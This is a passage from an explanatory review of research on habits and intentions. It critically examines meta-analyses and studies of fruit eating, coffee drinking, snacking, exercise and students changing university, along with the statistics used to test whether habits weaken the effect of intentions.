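The results over time fit habit theory less well. Habit's coefficient was .301 when researchers measured behavior within four weeks and .170 when they waited longer. A habit should last, so its coefficient should fall no more than intention's, which hardly changed (.337 and .323). The paper's table and results section both show habit's decline, although its abstract says that habit predicted behavior better over longer gaps.

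Hagger and colleagues suggest that the shorter gap inflates the result because people answer similar questions about themselves close together. That would be the shared-error explanation, but another of their comparisons gives it little support. The coefficient for habit was .224 in studies with self-reported behavior and .229 in studies with other measures, while the coefficient for intention fell from .287 to .182. The .229 estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from .164 to .293, because so few studies used other measures.

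These comparisons used only the model without past behavior, so we can't tell from them how much of past behavior's own coefficient comes from matching reports. Shared error should matter most for that coefficient, because the questions about past and later behavior ask about the same thing.

The fruit study suggests that the amount could be substantial. Its questionnaire asked how many days a week people ate fruit and how much they ate on those days. An earlier test compared this method with people's accounts of what they had eaten on two particular days. The questionnaire placed only 52 percent of people in the correct third of consumption (guessing would place 33 percent), and the two methods correlated .68 for men and .75 for women. Yet in the fruit study, people's answers correlated .80 with their answers to the same questions a month later. Two days may not reflect someone's usual diet,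 so the earlier test makes the questionnaire look less accurate than it is. Still, some of the stability in the reports probably comes from how people answer rather than from what they eat.

### What past behavior does to the other predictors

In 2018, Hagger and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the reasoned action approach, a later version of the theory of planned behavior that splits attitude, norms and control into two parts each. They added correlations with past behavior to an earlier set of results on health behavior. Including past behavior generally weakened the theory's predictors, and in particular the link between intention and behavior. How pleasant people expect the act to be, how common they think it is, and how confident they are of managing it also had weaker indirect effects on behavior through intention.

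Hagger and colleagues conclude that habitual processes have a prominent role in health behavior. This goes further than their evidence, because they used past behavior as a stand-in for habit and so could not separate habit from other explanations. They also expected past behavior to predict better, and intention worse, for acts that people do often, which might have supported their conclusion. Past behavior and intention both predicted somewhat better for those acts, but neither difference was significant.

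*Predicting fruit consumption* measured habit and past behavior separately. De Vries and colleagues surveyed 574 Dutch adults online, 498 of them again a month later and 434 after two months. The table shows how the main predictors of fruit consumption at one month changed when the researchers added habit, previous consumption or both. Each column also controls for age, sex, education and social influences.

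| | Neither | Habit added | Previous consumption added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | .23 | .09 | .11 | .07 |
| Confidence in being able to do it | .36 | .09 | .12 | .04 |
| Intention | .08 | .04 | −.01 | −.01 |
| Habit strength | | .53 | | .20 |
| Previous consumption | | | .67 | .60 |
| Variance explained | 41% | 50% | 65% | 66% |

Once habit and previous consumption were both in the model, nothing else was a significant predictor. Intention had added little even before then, because attitude and confidence already accounted for most of what it predicted. Habit added only one percentage point to a model that included previous consumption, although it looked like a strong predictor on its own. Previous consumption added 16 points to a model that included habit. After two months, habit's coefficient was .09 and no longer significant, while previous consumption's was still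 .58.

Attitudes and confidence could still affect behavior despite results like these. Hagger and colleagues warn that if past behavior leaves a theory's predictors with nothing to explain, changing those predictors won't change behavior, but this doesn't follow. Suppose that people who like fruit ate more of it last month because they like it, and will eat more next month for the same reason. Among people who ate equal amounts last month, liking fruit would then predict little about how much they eat next month. But someone who came to dislike fruit would presumably eat less of it.

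### How much of the prediction comes from habit?

The same reasoning applies to habit, which makes habit's share harder to estimate. De Vries and colleagues tested two pathways. In the first, fruit consumption at the start affects habit a month later, which affects consumption at two months. Habit accounted for about 14 percent of the effect of earlier consumption, close to the 12 percent in the 2023 meta-analysis. In the second, habit at the start affects consumption at one month, which is associated with consumption at two months. Consumption at one month accounted for 83 percent of the effect of habit.

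Habit theory predicts the second result, though the result could also suggest that habit strength is mostly an indirect measure of past behavior. If a person habitually eats an apple with lunch, the habit affects her consumption in both months, so controlling for the first month's consumption removes much of the habit's measured effect on the second. *Predicting fruit consumption* adds that two measures of consumption resemble each other more than either resembles a habit scale, which would also inflate the 83 percent.

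So a model that includes past behavior probably underestimates habit's contribution. Leaving past behavior out probably overestimates it, because people with high habit scores also tend to like the act, have the opportunity to do it, and report doing it often. Based on the correlations in the 2023 meta-analysis, habit scores add about five percentage points of explained variance to intention alone, and about one point when past behavior is also in the model. Habit's contribution beyond intention, as far as current habit scores can measure it, probably lies between these two figures.

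Habit could contribute more than the scores measure. Hagger and colleagues point out that the scores omit parts of what habit theory describes, such as how noticeable the cue is and whether the act continues regardless of the person's goals. Better scores might therefore account for some of the remaining 68 percent. Random error is unlikely to be the main problem, at least in the fruit study, where answers to the habit statements were highly consistent with one another (a reliability of .95 out of 1).

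On this evidence, habit as researchers now measure it explains roughly an eighth of the association between past and later behavior. The coefficient of .45 that Ouellette and Wood found in stable contexts does not measure the strength of habit. Most of the association could come from habits that the scores miss, other causes that persist, poorly measured intentions or repeated errors in self-reports, and correlations can't show how much each contributes. Separating them would require experiments that change people's habits without changing the other causes, which none of the 267 studies did.

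## Are stated intentions partly reports of past behavior?

The analyses so far correct for the overlap between stated intentions and past behavior, but they don't explain it. Some of the overlap may arise while people fill in the questionnaire. Suppose a researcher asks a woman who drinks coffee every morning whether she intends to drink coffee tomorrow. She will probably answer yes, even if she has made no plan. She may think of what she usually does and expect to do it again.

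### Inferred intentions and earlier intentions

In 1972 the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that people often learn about their own attitudes the way they learn about other people's, by observing behavior. For example, someone unsure whether she likes a radio station may conclude that she does because she always has it on. In Bem's self-perception theory, people rely on this inference most when they have little inner evidence of their attitudes.

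Ouellette and Wood apply the theory to intentions. People who have often done something without being forced to are likely to infer that they meant to do it, and so to say they intend to do it again. A wish to seem consistent could also lead them to say this.

But an earlier intention could also explain why past behavior and stated intentions agree. The coffee drinker may have decided years ago to drink coffee because she works better with it, and stuck to that decision. The decision would then have caused both her past coffee drinking and her answer, and she would give the same answer even if she had lost track of how often she drinks coffee. If she instead infers her intention from what she remembers doing, she may have had no intention until the researcher asked.

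Both explanations predict a correlation between past behavior and stated intention, so the correlation alone can't distinguish them. But if people work out an intention only when asked, their answer should depend on what they have just been thinking about and on whether the question asks for a plan or a forecast. These details should matter less if people already have an intention and only need to recall it.

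### The evidence in Ouellette and Wood's meta-analysis

The table shows how strongly stated intentions correlated with past behavior, attitudes and subjective norms in the studies that Ouellette and Wood pooled. Each correlation is based on 10 to 13 results.

| Correlation with stated intention | Frequent acts in stable contexts | Rare acts in unstable contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Past behavior | .60 | .32 |
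| Attitude toward the act | .44 | .51 |
| Subjective norm | .16 | .39 |

Ouellette and Wood had not predicted the difference in the first row. They suggest that people asked about an everyday act answer from recent occasions, which come to mind easily, and don't think much about the act's merits or what others want. For rare acts, people have fewer occasions to recall and rely more on their attitudes and other people's wishes.

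An earlier intention could produce much the same pattern. Someone who intends to drink milk every day can usually do it, so her past behavior will match her intention, but someone who has intended for years to give blood may have had few chances. Past behavior would then correlate less with intention for rare acts, even if nobody inferred an intention from past behavior. The low correlation for norms in stable contexts may only mean that few people care whether others want them to drink milk.

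Ouellette's television study suggests otherwise. Among students with a fixed routine before watching, intention correlated .70 with attitude, nearly twice its correlation with past viewing. Among those without one, intention correlated .55 with attitude and slightly more with past viewing. So the students with a routine seem to have based their answers more on how much they liked television than on how much they had watched, though the groups were small.

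Comparing studies by the order of their questions is a more direct test. Past behavior correlated .64 with intention in studies that asked about past behavior first, and .41 in studies that asked about intention first. Self-perception theory predicts this difference, since people who have just reported how often they exercise have that answer in mind when they say whether they intend to exercise.

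However, only five studies asked about past behavior first, while 28 asked about intention first, and nobody assigned the order at random across studies, so the five may have differed in other ways. If most of them were about frequent acts in stable contexts, a correlation near .60 would be expected whatever the order. They may also have measured past behavior better. Studies with more than one question about past behavior found an average correlation of .63 with intention, compared with .39 for studies with only one, a gap as large as the one for question order.

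Even if the order effect is real, it can't account for most of the overlap between past behavior and stated intentions. Most of the studies asked about intention first and still found a correlation of .41. Some of that correlation could still come from people inferring their intentions from past behavior, since they can recall what they usually do without a researcher's prompt.

The wording of the question made less difference. People asked what they expect to do, rather than what they intend to do, have to make a forecast, and would sensibly consider their past behavior. Past behavior correlated .45 with expectations and .40 with intentions, a difference of about four percentage points in shared variance. Ouellette and Wood report the difference as statistically significant, but their test, like their test of the coefficients, doesn't account for how much results varied between studies,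 so something other than the wording could easily have caused it.

Ouellette and Wood also tested whether past behavior affects intentions only by changing people's beliefs, as the theory of planned behavior implies. Past behavior still predicted intention in 19 of 22 studies that controlled for attitude and subjective norm, and in 8 of 9 that also controlled for perceived control. They estimate the remaining correlations at .25 and .28. This is evidence against the view that past behavior affects intentions only by teaching people what an act is like. But an intention that has lasted for months would also leave a correlation after these controls, since it would have influenced the earlier behavior too.

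These results make it plausible that people partly infer their intentions from what they usually do, but they don't establish how much. A better test would randomize the order of the questions, or change what people believe about their past behavior and see whether their stated intentions also change.

### Do people know what prompts their habits?

Self-perception theory applies best when people have little inner evidence, so it matters how much of it habitual acts leave. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) had people record each hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. People tended to think about something else while doing things they did almost daily in a stable context, but tended to think about what they were doing during less practiced acts. A person who was thinking about work while she made coffee will later remember little about why she made it.

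Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *How do habits guide behavior?*, compared what people believe prompts their habits with what seems to prompt them. They first asked 105 students how important their goals and the external context were in causing them to run and to speak loudly in sports stadiums. Students with stronger habits, scored as frequency times context stability, rated both their goals (correlations of .37 for running and .32 for speaking loudly) and the context (.41 and .42) as more important.

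In the next study, each student named a place where they ran, such as a gym, and two goals, such as relaxing. Later, a computer showed 53 of them a word for 33 milliseconds, too briefly to notice, and then a string of letters. The students decided whether the letters made a real word. If someone's memory links "gym" closely with "running", a flash of "gym" should help them recognize "running" faster.

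Students with stronger running habits recognized "running" and "jogging" faster after a flash of the place where they ran, by about 3.5 milliseconds for each point on the 16-point habit scale. After a flash of their goals, habit strength made no difference to their speed. Yet students with stronger habits rated their goals as more important reasons for running (a correlation of .54). These importance ratings were also unrelated to how quickly goal words and running words brought each other to mind (a correlation of .07).

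The evidence is suggestive but weak. The difference between places and goals was barely significant (*p* = .048), and recognizing a word is very different from going for a run. A wish to lose weight could make someone run each morning without making her recognize the word "running" any faster. Neal and colleagues also found links between running and goals in runners with moderately strong habits, so those runners may have been right to say that their goals led them to run.

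Their last study measured how loudly 102 students spoke. Each student searched photographs of either stadiums or kitchens for a hidden boot and said "boot" when they found it. Among those who saw stadiums, students with a stronger habit of visiting the campus stadiums spoke louder, by about one decibel per point of habit strength. Habit strength made almost no difference among those who saw kitchens. The researchers had told half the students that they would visit a stadium afterwards, to give them a goal of being loud. Those students showed a stronger wish to come across as loud, but this did not significantly change how loudly they spoke or how much the photographs affected regular visitors.

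Neal and colleagues conclude that context prompts strong habits and that people mistakenly credit their goals for the resulting behavior. The stadium study supports the first conclusion better than the word task does, because it measured what people did. But its habit score measured visits to stadiums rather than loud speech, and a study of this size could miss a modest effect of the goal.

Other psychologists dispute the general conclusion. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a reply to a later review by Wood and others, argues that habit researchers dismiss goal-directed explanations of habitual behavior too easily. If the reply is right, a runner who says she runs to stay fit may be reporting the true cause.

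### Coffee, tiredness and requests for help

*Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) tested whether people overlook habit when they explain their own behavior. Earlier research gave some reason to expect that they would not, because it suggested that people readily attribute their own acts to their surroundings, which contain the cues that prompt habits.

One of the two studies followed 112 American college students who drank coffee. The students estimated that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink it. The researchers then recorded the students' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week, as USC Today describes, and found that habit was as strong an influence as tiredness.

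The students may have been less wrong than this makes them seem. How well tiredness and habit predict coffee drinking depends partly on how much tiredness varied that week and how much the students' habits differed. A student asked what drives her coffee drinking may not have been thinking about either kind of variation. She might also have meant that tiredness determines when she has an extra cup, which could be true even if habit accounts for most of her coffee.

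The other study, an online experiment with 809 adults, avoids some of this difficulty because the researchers created the habit. Participants did a recall task meant to affect their mood, practiced pressing a key, and then received a request for help. Those who had practiced the key that meant "no" refused more often, but participants mostly attributed their decisions to their mood. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports that, across the two studies, habit predicted behavior as well as or better than mood or tiredness, but participants' explanations emphasized how they felt.

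Participants made the same mistake when the researchers paid them to be accurate, so they were probably not just trying to look thoughtful. They also made it when they explained other people's behavior, even though they couldn't feel those people's tiredness. This fits Bem's idea that people explain their own behavior much as they explain other people's.

These studies are about how people explain their behavior, though, not how they state their intentions. They support the assumption that people have limited access to what prompts a habitual act and give a plausible reason instead, but they don't show that people work out their intentions by recalling how often they have done something. A coffee drinker could overlook habit when she explains why she had coffee this morning and still rely on her routine when she predicts whether she'll have it tomorrow.

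### Why a restated habit adds little to a prediction

If people do answer this way, their stated intentions can correlate well with later behavior and still add almost nothing to a prediction that already uses past behavior. Suppose, with invented figures, that past and later behavior correlate .60, and that stated intention is only a report of past behavior with some random error, so that it correlates .80 with past behavior. Intention will then correlate .80 × .60 = .48 with later behavior, which is close to the average for real studies. But in a regression that includes past behavior, intention's standardized coefficient will be zero, because its numerator, *b* − *ac*, is .48 − .48.

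The same product gives a benchmark for the correlations behind Ouellette and Wood's path models. If intentions only restated past behavior, they would correlate .64 × .70 = .45 with later behavior in stable contexts, but the actual correlation was .59. In unstable contexts, the benchmark is .15 and the actual correlation was .67. Stated intentions therefore added some information about later behavior beyond what past behavior provided, even for everyday acts, though much less than for rare ones.

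Part of that additional information may still be about past behavior. If people also consult their memory when they state an intention, the stated intention is in effect a second measure of past behavior, and two imperfect measures predict better than one.

The small coefficient for intention in stable contexts could therefore mean that intentions have little control over habitual acts, or that people's answers don't measure an intention distinct from the habit. The coffee drinker might drink coffee to stay alert at work, but a question about tomorrow's coffee would not measure that intention separately from the habit.

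For most everyday acts the difference is hard to see, because habits and intentions usually agree. In a diary study covered by Neuroscience News, 105 people in Britain and Australia reported what they were doing six times a day for a week. They described 65 percent of their acts as started by habit and 76 percent as in line with their intentions, so at least 41 percent must have been both. Some of these intentions may have been inferred from the acts themselves, as when a person who is already making coffee when the question arrives concludes that she intended to. Researchers can learn more about whether intentions control habits from people whose intentions conflict with what they usually do, such as a daily coffee drinker who has decided to stop.

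## Do strong habits weaken the effect of intentions?

When a daily coffee drinker decides to stop, her habit conflicts with her intention. In Triandis's theory, the more practiced her habit is, the less her intention affects what she does. Intentions should therefore predict behavior less well among people with stronger habits.

The claim that strong habits weaken the effect of intentions goes further than the claim that habit and intention both predict behavior. If habit only adds its own effect, people with a strong coffee habit drink more coffee than others with the same intention, but when they decide to cut down, they drop as many cups a week as anyone else. If strong habits also weaken the effect of intentions, they drop fewer cups after making the same decision. A campaign that persuades people to cut down would then be least effective for those with the strongest habits.

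### Testing for an interaction

Researchers test the claim with a regression that includes the product of the intention and habit scores as an extra predictor, called the interaction term:

predicted behavior = *b*₀ + *b*₁*I* + *b*₂*H* + *b*₃(*I* × *H*)

Here *I* and *H* are how far a person's intention and habit scores lie above or below the sample average. A one-point rise in intention changes predicted behavior by *b*₁ + *b*₃*H*. If *b*₃ is zero, intention has the same effect on everyone, however large habit's own effect (*b*₂) is. If *b*₁ is positive and *b*₃ is negative, the effect of intention shrinks as habit grows. In an invented example with both scores in standard deviations, *b*₁ is .40 and *b*₃ is −.15. The effect of intention is then .55 for someone one standard deviation below average in habit, .40 at the average, and .25 one standard deviation above it. Researchers usually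 report the effect at these three levels of habit, which they call weak, moderate and strong.

The signs reverse when the intention is to avoid the habitual act. A stronger intention then goes with less of the act, so *b*₁ is negative, and *b*₃ is positive if habit weakens the intention's effect.

Ouellette and Wood mostly compared different acts when they contrasted stable and unstable contexts, so their comparison can't show whether intentions have less effect on what people do when they have a stronger habit of doing the same act. When Ji and Wood began their research, they knew of only four published studies that had reported this interaction between habit and intention.

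### Fast food, television news and the bus

Ji and Wood (2007), in *Purchase and Consumption Habits*, asked 117 students in one study and 116 in another to report every evening for a week whether they had bought fast food or watched television news. The second group also reported taking the bus. At the start, the students estimated how often they did each thing in a week and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they intended to do it in the coming week. They also rated how consistently they did it in the same place, at the same time, with the same people and in the same mood. Ji and Wood multiplied frequency by each of these four ratings to get four habit scores for each act.

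The table shows how much more often students did each act for every extra point of intention, when the habit score used stability of place. The percentages are converted from the published coefficients, which describe the logarithm of the number of times students did the act.

| | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying fast food | +31% | +12% | −5% (not significant) |
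| Watching television news | +34% | +22% | +13% |
| Taking the bus | +63% | +32% | +7% (not significant) |

Triandis's theory predicts this pattern, but the result depended on which habit score was used. The interaction between habit and intention was significant with all four scores for television news, two of the four for fast food, and only one, stability of company, for the bus. The bus result in the table just missed significance.

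Ji and Wood conclude that intentions guided behavior only when people had no strong habit. Their results for buying fast food and taking the bus fit this conclusion, but intention still significantly predicted watching the news among students with a strong habit of watching it.

The news result also depends on measuring the effect in percentages. Students in the top third for habit watched the news 5.5 times that week on average, compared with 1.3 times for the bottom third. Thirteen percent of 5.5 is about 0.7, and 34 percent of 1.3 is about 0.4. By this rough calculation, an additional point of intention went with at least as many additional viewings among students with strong habits. The fast-food result doesn't depend on using percentages, because intention had almost no effect there when habits were strong.

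The abstract also says that participants repeated their habits even when they intended to do otherwise, but few can have had such intentions. Among students in the top third for fast-food habits, the average intention to buy fast food was 6.45 out of 7. Ji and Wood reply that answers in the strong-habit and weak-habit groups covered the same range, but a range depends only on the two most extreme answers. The standard deviation of intentions was about half as large in the strong-habit group as in the weak-habit group (0.96 compared with 1.79).

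Ji and Wood tested several other explanations and had more success ruling them out. People with strong habits were more certain of their intentions, so weakly held intentions are an unlikely explanation. People with strong habits might also think about the act in more general terms, such as grabbing something quick and convenient when they are on the go. When Ji and Wood asked about intentions in those terms, the interaction remained for fast food and the bus, but not for television news. The published table for fast food seems to print the bus results by mistake, though the text reports the two separately.

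They also checked how students estimated their past behavior. Some recalled particular occasions, and others used a general rate, such as once every weekday. Controlling for this did not change the interaction for fast food, but it made the interaction for television news nonsignificant. Only the first study asked about estimation, so the smaller sample may partly explain the loss of significance. Overall, the evidence is fairly good for fast food and weaker for the other two acts.

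### Do other studies find the same interaction?

In 2011, Gardner, de Bruijn and Lally reviewed studies of diet and physical activity and found that eight of nine tests agreed with habit theory. They concluded that changing people's motivation would not change unhealthy habits. Gardner later co-wrote several of the papers that cast doubt on this.

*Towards parsimony in habit measurement* (Gardner, Abraham and colleagues, 2012) reported 11 tests that used a habit scale of four statements about automaticity. Seven of the tests were new analyses of published data, and the 2011 review had probably included some of that data. The table gives the standardized coefficient for intention at each level of habit.

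| Act | Participants | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit | *p* for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating fruit | 538 | .44 | .38 | .24 | .003 |
| Cycling | 538 | .31 | .23 | .22 | .13 |
| Exercising | 538 | .27 | .22 | .15 | .04 |
| Eating fat (intention to limit it) | 748 | −.36 | −.23 | −.11 | .007 |
| Cycling for transport | 317 | .56 | .37 | .18 | <.001 |
| Binge drinking | 109 | .35 | .52 | .68 | .052 |
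| Sport or vigorous exercise | 153 | .52 | .38 | .48 | .40 |
| Driving to campus | 105 | .69 | .41 | .12 | <.001 |
| Cycling to campus | 102 | .21 | .08 | −.05 | .04 |
| Alcohol with dinner | 204 | .56 | .46 | .35 | .02 |
| High-calorie snacks (intention to avoid them) | 188 | not given | not given | not given | .35 |

Seven of the 11 tests found that intention predicted behavior significantly less strongly when habits were strong. In five of those seven, intention still significantly predicted behavior among people with strong habits. The exceptions were driving and cycling to campus. If these results are right, a strong habit usually reduces the effect of intention without removing it.

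The binge-drinking result was in the opposite direction and almost reached significance. Intentions predicted drinking best among habitual binge drinkers. The 11 tests are also not fully independent, because the first three used the same 538 people. The test of alcohol with dinner compared intentions with drinking in the previous week, which the intentions can't have caused.

For physical activity, the results are more mixed than the 2011 count suggests. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, cite a review with 14 tests of whether past behavior or habit changes the effect of intention. The effect was significantly weaker in seven tests and significantly stronger in four.

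Experiments can show whether changing people's intentions changes what they do. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. According to Hagger and colleagues, it found a stronger link between intention and behavior for acts that are unlikely to become habits. Their own 2023 meta-analysis found no such difference.

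The experiments are better evidence that intentions cause behavior. But nobody randomly assigned which acts could become habits, so the two groups of acts may differ in other ways, as Ouellette and Wood's did. Both meta-analyses also compared kinds of acts, and each kind is done by some people with strong habits and others with weak ones. The 2023 result is therefore evidence that people don't generally lose control over everyday acts, but it doesn't rule out that those with the strongest habits do.

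### When the intention is to break the habit

Most of these tests asked about a habit and an intention to do the same thing, such as a habit of snacking and an intention to snack. Gardner, Corbridge and McGowan (2015), in *Do habits always override intentions?*, object that someone with a weak intention to snack does not necessarily intend to avoid snacks. She may have no intention either way, in which case her snacking doesn't show that her habit overrode one.

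They therefore asked 239 British adults how automatic it was for them to eat unhealthy snacks and how firmly they intended to avoid doing so over the next two weeks. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had eaten each of 21 foods and how large the portions were. Fourteen of the foods, including chocolate, crisps and pastries, counted as unhealthy.

Stronger snacking habits predicted more snacking (coefficient .23), and stronger intentions to avoid snacks predicted less (−.17). If habits weaken the effect of intentions, as habit theory predicts, the interaction between the two should be positive. The estimate was −.08, which would mean that intentions had more effect on people with stronger habits, but it was not significant (*p* = .21). It stayed slightly negative when Gardner and colleagues changed which other factors they controlled for.

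The study was large enough for its nonsignificant result to be informative. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent interval for the interaction from about −.20 to .04. At the upper end, moving from a moderate to a strong habit would weaken the coefficient for intention by about .04, from −.17 to about −.13. In the seven tests that found an interaction in 2012, the same change in habit weakened it by between .07 and .29.

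The snacking study also had a better mix of people than most. Habit and intention correlated only −.18, so the sample probably included people with every combination of the two, although Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that many participants had no direct conflict between them. Other tests of opposed habits and intentions also found no interaction, including the high-calorie snack study in the table and the studies of active travel to school and healthy eating that Gardner and colleagues cite.

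Their measure of behavior may still hide conflicts between habits and intentions, because it combines every occasion over two weeks into one total. Someone might refuse a biscuit at work, where she remembers her plan, and eat three in front of the television without thinking. Her intention may have prevailed completely at work and her habit completely in front of the television, but the regression would show only that each had some influence.

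### Can the data create a false interaction?

Rebar, Rhodes and Gardner (2019), in *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention*, argue that much of the evidence for the interaction may be a statistical byproduct. People usually form habits by repeating things they intend to do, so few have a strong habit and a weak intention. A regression still predicts what those few do by extending a line fitted to everyone else. In Ji and Wood's study, habit and intention correlated between .71 and .77 for taking the bus, so the prediction for strong habits and weak intentions rests on very few students.

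The relationship between intention and behavior may also not be a straight line. Suppose that exercise rises with intention at first and then levels off because people have limited free time. People with strong habits mostly have strong intentions, so they are on the flat part of the curve, while people with weak habits are more often on the steep part. If researchers then fit a model that assumes straight lines, intentions will appear to matter less when habits are strong, even if habit does not change their effect. If the curve instead gets steeper at strong intentions, they will appear to matter more when habits are strong. Differences in the shape of the curve could therefore explain some of the conflicting results for physical activity.

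Rebar and colleagues illustrated their argument with three simulated datasets of 100 people each. In the first, intention, habit and behavior were unrelated. In the second, they correlated about as strongly as in real studies of physical activity. The third kept those correlations but gave the scores a more realistic distribution, in which most people had strong intentions and almost nobody exercised without intending to.

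Comparing correlations between groups can suggest an interaction when the regression slopes don't differ, because a correlation can shrink just because people's scores vary less. In the realistic dataset, nobody with a strong habit had a weak intention. The correlation between intention and behavior was .59 for people with weak habits, .50 for those with moderate habits and .40 for those with strong habits, as habit theory would predict, but the slope was almost the same for moderate and strong habits (.57 and .58).

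The simulation gives less support to Rebar and colleagues' claim that realistic data exaggerate the interaction term. The estimates were −0.17 for the unrelated data, 0.01 for the correlated data and 0.07 for the realistic data. Habit theory predicts a negative interaction, but the realistic estimate is positive and very imprecise (half of the resampled estimates fell outside −0.46 to 0.69). The only clearly negative estimate came from data with no built-in relationships, so it must be due to chance. To show how often a false interaction occurs, Rebar and colleagues would have needed to generate many separate datasets and count the significant results. Instead, they resampled the same 100 people 7,500 times, which repeats any chance patterns in that sample.

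Their general warning still seems right, because it doesn't depend on the simulation. It applies most strongly to studies in which habits and intentions agree, which provide nearly all the support for the interaction. Studies in which they conflict are less exposed to the problem and have found no interaction, but there are only a few of them.

### Experience may first strengthen intentions

Intentions may also predict behavior best after a moderate amount of practice. Conner and Norman describe evidence for this inverted U. Someone who has never been to a gym may sincerely intend to go three times a week without knowing how tiring it is or how long the trip takes. After a few weeks, her intentions are better informed and predict her behavior more accurately. After several years, she may go automatically, and her stated intention may again be a poor predictor of whether she goes.

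The usual interaction term can't detect this pattern, because it represents the effect of intention as changing by the same amount with each additional point of habit. Suppose the effect of intention is .20 for beginners, .50 for people with some experience and .20 for veterans, to use invented figures. Experience would appear to strengthen the effect in a sample of mostly beginners and weaken it in a sample of mostly veterans. A sample with equal numbers of both might show no interaction. Researchers can test for the curve by adding a term that multiplies intention by the square of past behavior.

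The inverted U could therefore reconcile the seven physical activity tests that found a weaker effect with the four that found a stronger one. But researchers could make it fit almost any mixture of results unless they say in advance how much experience it takes to reach the peak. The inverted U also concerns past behavior rather than habit itself.

### When can people override a habit?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a weak intention and an opposing intention as the same thing. A runner who feels lukewarm about going out in the rain has a weak intention to run, and she may go anyway out of habit. If she has decided to rest an injured knee, she intends not to run and will probably stay at home. Rebar and colleagues similarly suggest that habit helps people keep exercising when their motivation dips, but is unlikely to make someone exercise who strongly intends not to.

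People may need self-control to act on an intention that opposes a habit. On this view, when they are too tired or distracted to restrain themselves, they follow the habit whatever they intend. Gardner and colleagues cite a study by Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) in which people could hold back unwanted habits when their self-control was high but were less able to when it was low. They also describe a diary study in which students recorded the unwanted things they did and how they tried to stop. Watching themselves closely in places where the habit usually started worked well, and better than distracting themselves.

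This position fits the snacking results better than the claim that strong habits always weaken intentions. It would also explain why two-week totals show separate effects of habit and intention, if people's self-control varies over the two weeks. But Gardner and colleagues did not measure self-control, so their study can't confirm this explanation, and psychologists dispute whether using self-control depletes it. The explanation would also be circular if the only evidence that someone lacked self-control were that she gave in to a habit.

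How well formed an intention is may matter too. *The role of degree of intention formation*, a conference paper, describes two studies of health behaviors, with 865 and 387 people. The researchers called intentions well formed if they closely followed a person's attitudes, sense of what others wanted and perceived control. When intentions were well formed, they predicted behavior better and habit predicted it less well. In the second study, this was because well-formed intentions changed less over time. However, people who fill in questionnaires carefully will also give answers that fit together. Their stated intentions would then predict behavior better because their answers contain less random error, even if these people are no better at resisting habits.

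A stronger test is to change how people make decisions and see whether those with strong habits respond. Gardner and colleagues cite a study by Eriksson and others (2008) that asked drivers to plan each trip in a diary and consider other ways of traveling. Planning reduced car use most among the drivers with the strongest driving habits. Those drivers may have had more trips to cut, so the result doesn't prove that they responded more to planning. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong habits make deliberate decisions ineffective. The diary may have worked by making drivers choose how to travel before the usual cues prompted them to take the car.

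## What happens to habits when the setting changes?

If a familiar setting prompts a habit, leaving that setting should interrupt it. Suppose a student runs most afternoons because she passes a track on her way home from class. When she transfers to another university, she no longer passes a track, so she has to decide whether to run. She will look for a new route if she wants to keep running, but she will probably stop if she ran only because she passed the track.

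Habit theory therefore predicts that after a change of setting, people with strong habits will do the act less often, and their intentions will have more influence on how often they do it. The change should have less effect on someone who ran only now and then, since she was already deciding each time whether to run.

This is a better test of habit than correlations in a fixed setting, because people keep their lasting tastes and traits when they move. A student who loves running will still love it at her new university, and she will be just as disciplined and as inclined to exaggerate on questionnaires. If these tastes and traits explained why past running predicts later running, the prediction should be about as accurate after the transfer as before.

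But a move also removes other lasting causes of behavior. If her old university had a free gym and the new one charges, she may exercise less for that reason alone. A move can help separate the effects of habit from those of a person's tastes, but it doesn't show whether behavior changed because a cue was lost or because costs and options changed.

### Students who changed university

Wood and colleagues studied 115 students who were transferring to Texas A&M University. About a month before the semester began, and again four weeks into it, the students answered questions about exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television. About 70 percent moved to a new community, and the rest stayed in the same one.

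The habit score was frequency times context stability at the old university, as in Ji and Wood's study. The researchers measured the change in context in four ways. Students rated how different the circumstances were at the new university. They also reported, at both universities, where they usually did the act, whether they did it alone or with others, and whether their roommates did it. The researchers ran a regression for each of the four measures and three acts, 12 in all, to predict how often students did the act at the new university.

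| Measure of change | Exercise | Television | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' own rating | Habit disrupted, intentions took over | Habit disrupted (marginal) | Habit disrupted |
| Place | Habit disrupted | Intentions took over | No effect on habit |
| Company | No effect on habit | No effect on habit | Habit disrupted |
| Roommates' behavior | No effect on habit | No effect on habit | Habit disrupted (marginal), intentions took over |

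In six of the 12 regressions, a change of context reduced the act more among students with strong habits, although two of these results were only marginally significant. Three regressions showed significant evidence that intentions replaced habits as the predictor of the act when the context changed. There was one such result for each act, each with a different measure of change. Fewer than one would be expected by chance in 12 tests.

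The next table shows how strongly intentions predicted behavior in those three regressions. Each figure is the increase in how often students did the act, roughly in standard deviations, for each extra point of intention on a nine-point scale.

| | Weak habit, little change | Weak habit, more change | Strong habit, little change | Strong habit, more change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise (own rating) | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.16 | 0.51 |
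| Television (place) | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Newspaper (roommates) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

As habit theory predicts, intentions had little or no positive effect among students with strong habits whose context stayed much the same, and a clear effect among everyone else.

The television result is doubtful, however. The slopes above come from the paper's text, but in its regression table, the two terms that combine intention with a change of place have the opposite signs from those the slopes imply. If the table is right, intentions predicted viewing among people with strong viewing habits who stayed in the same kind of place (about 0.29) and hardly did so among those who changed it (about 0.06). Either the printed signs or the paper's interpretation must be wrong.

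In the other regressions where context change disrupted habits, intentions also tended to predict behavior more strongly after the change, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wood and colleagues suggest that students' behavior was still changing after a month, and that moods and other people's actions may have guided it temporarily.

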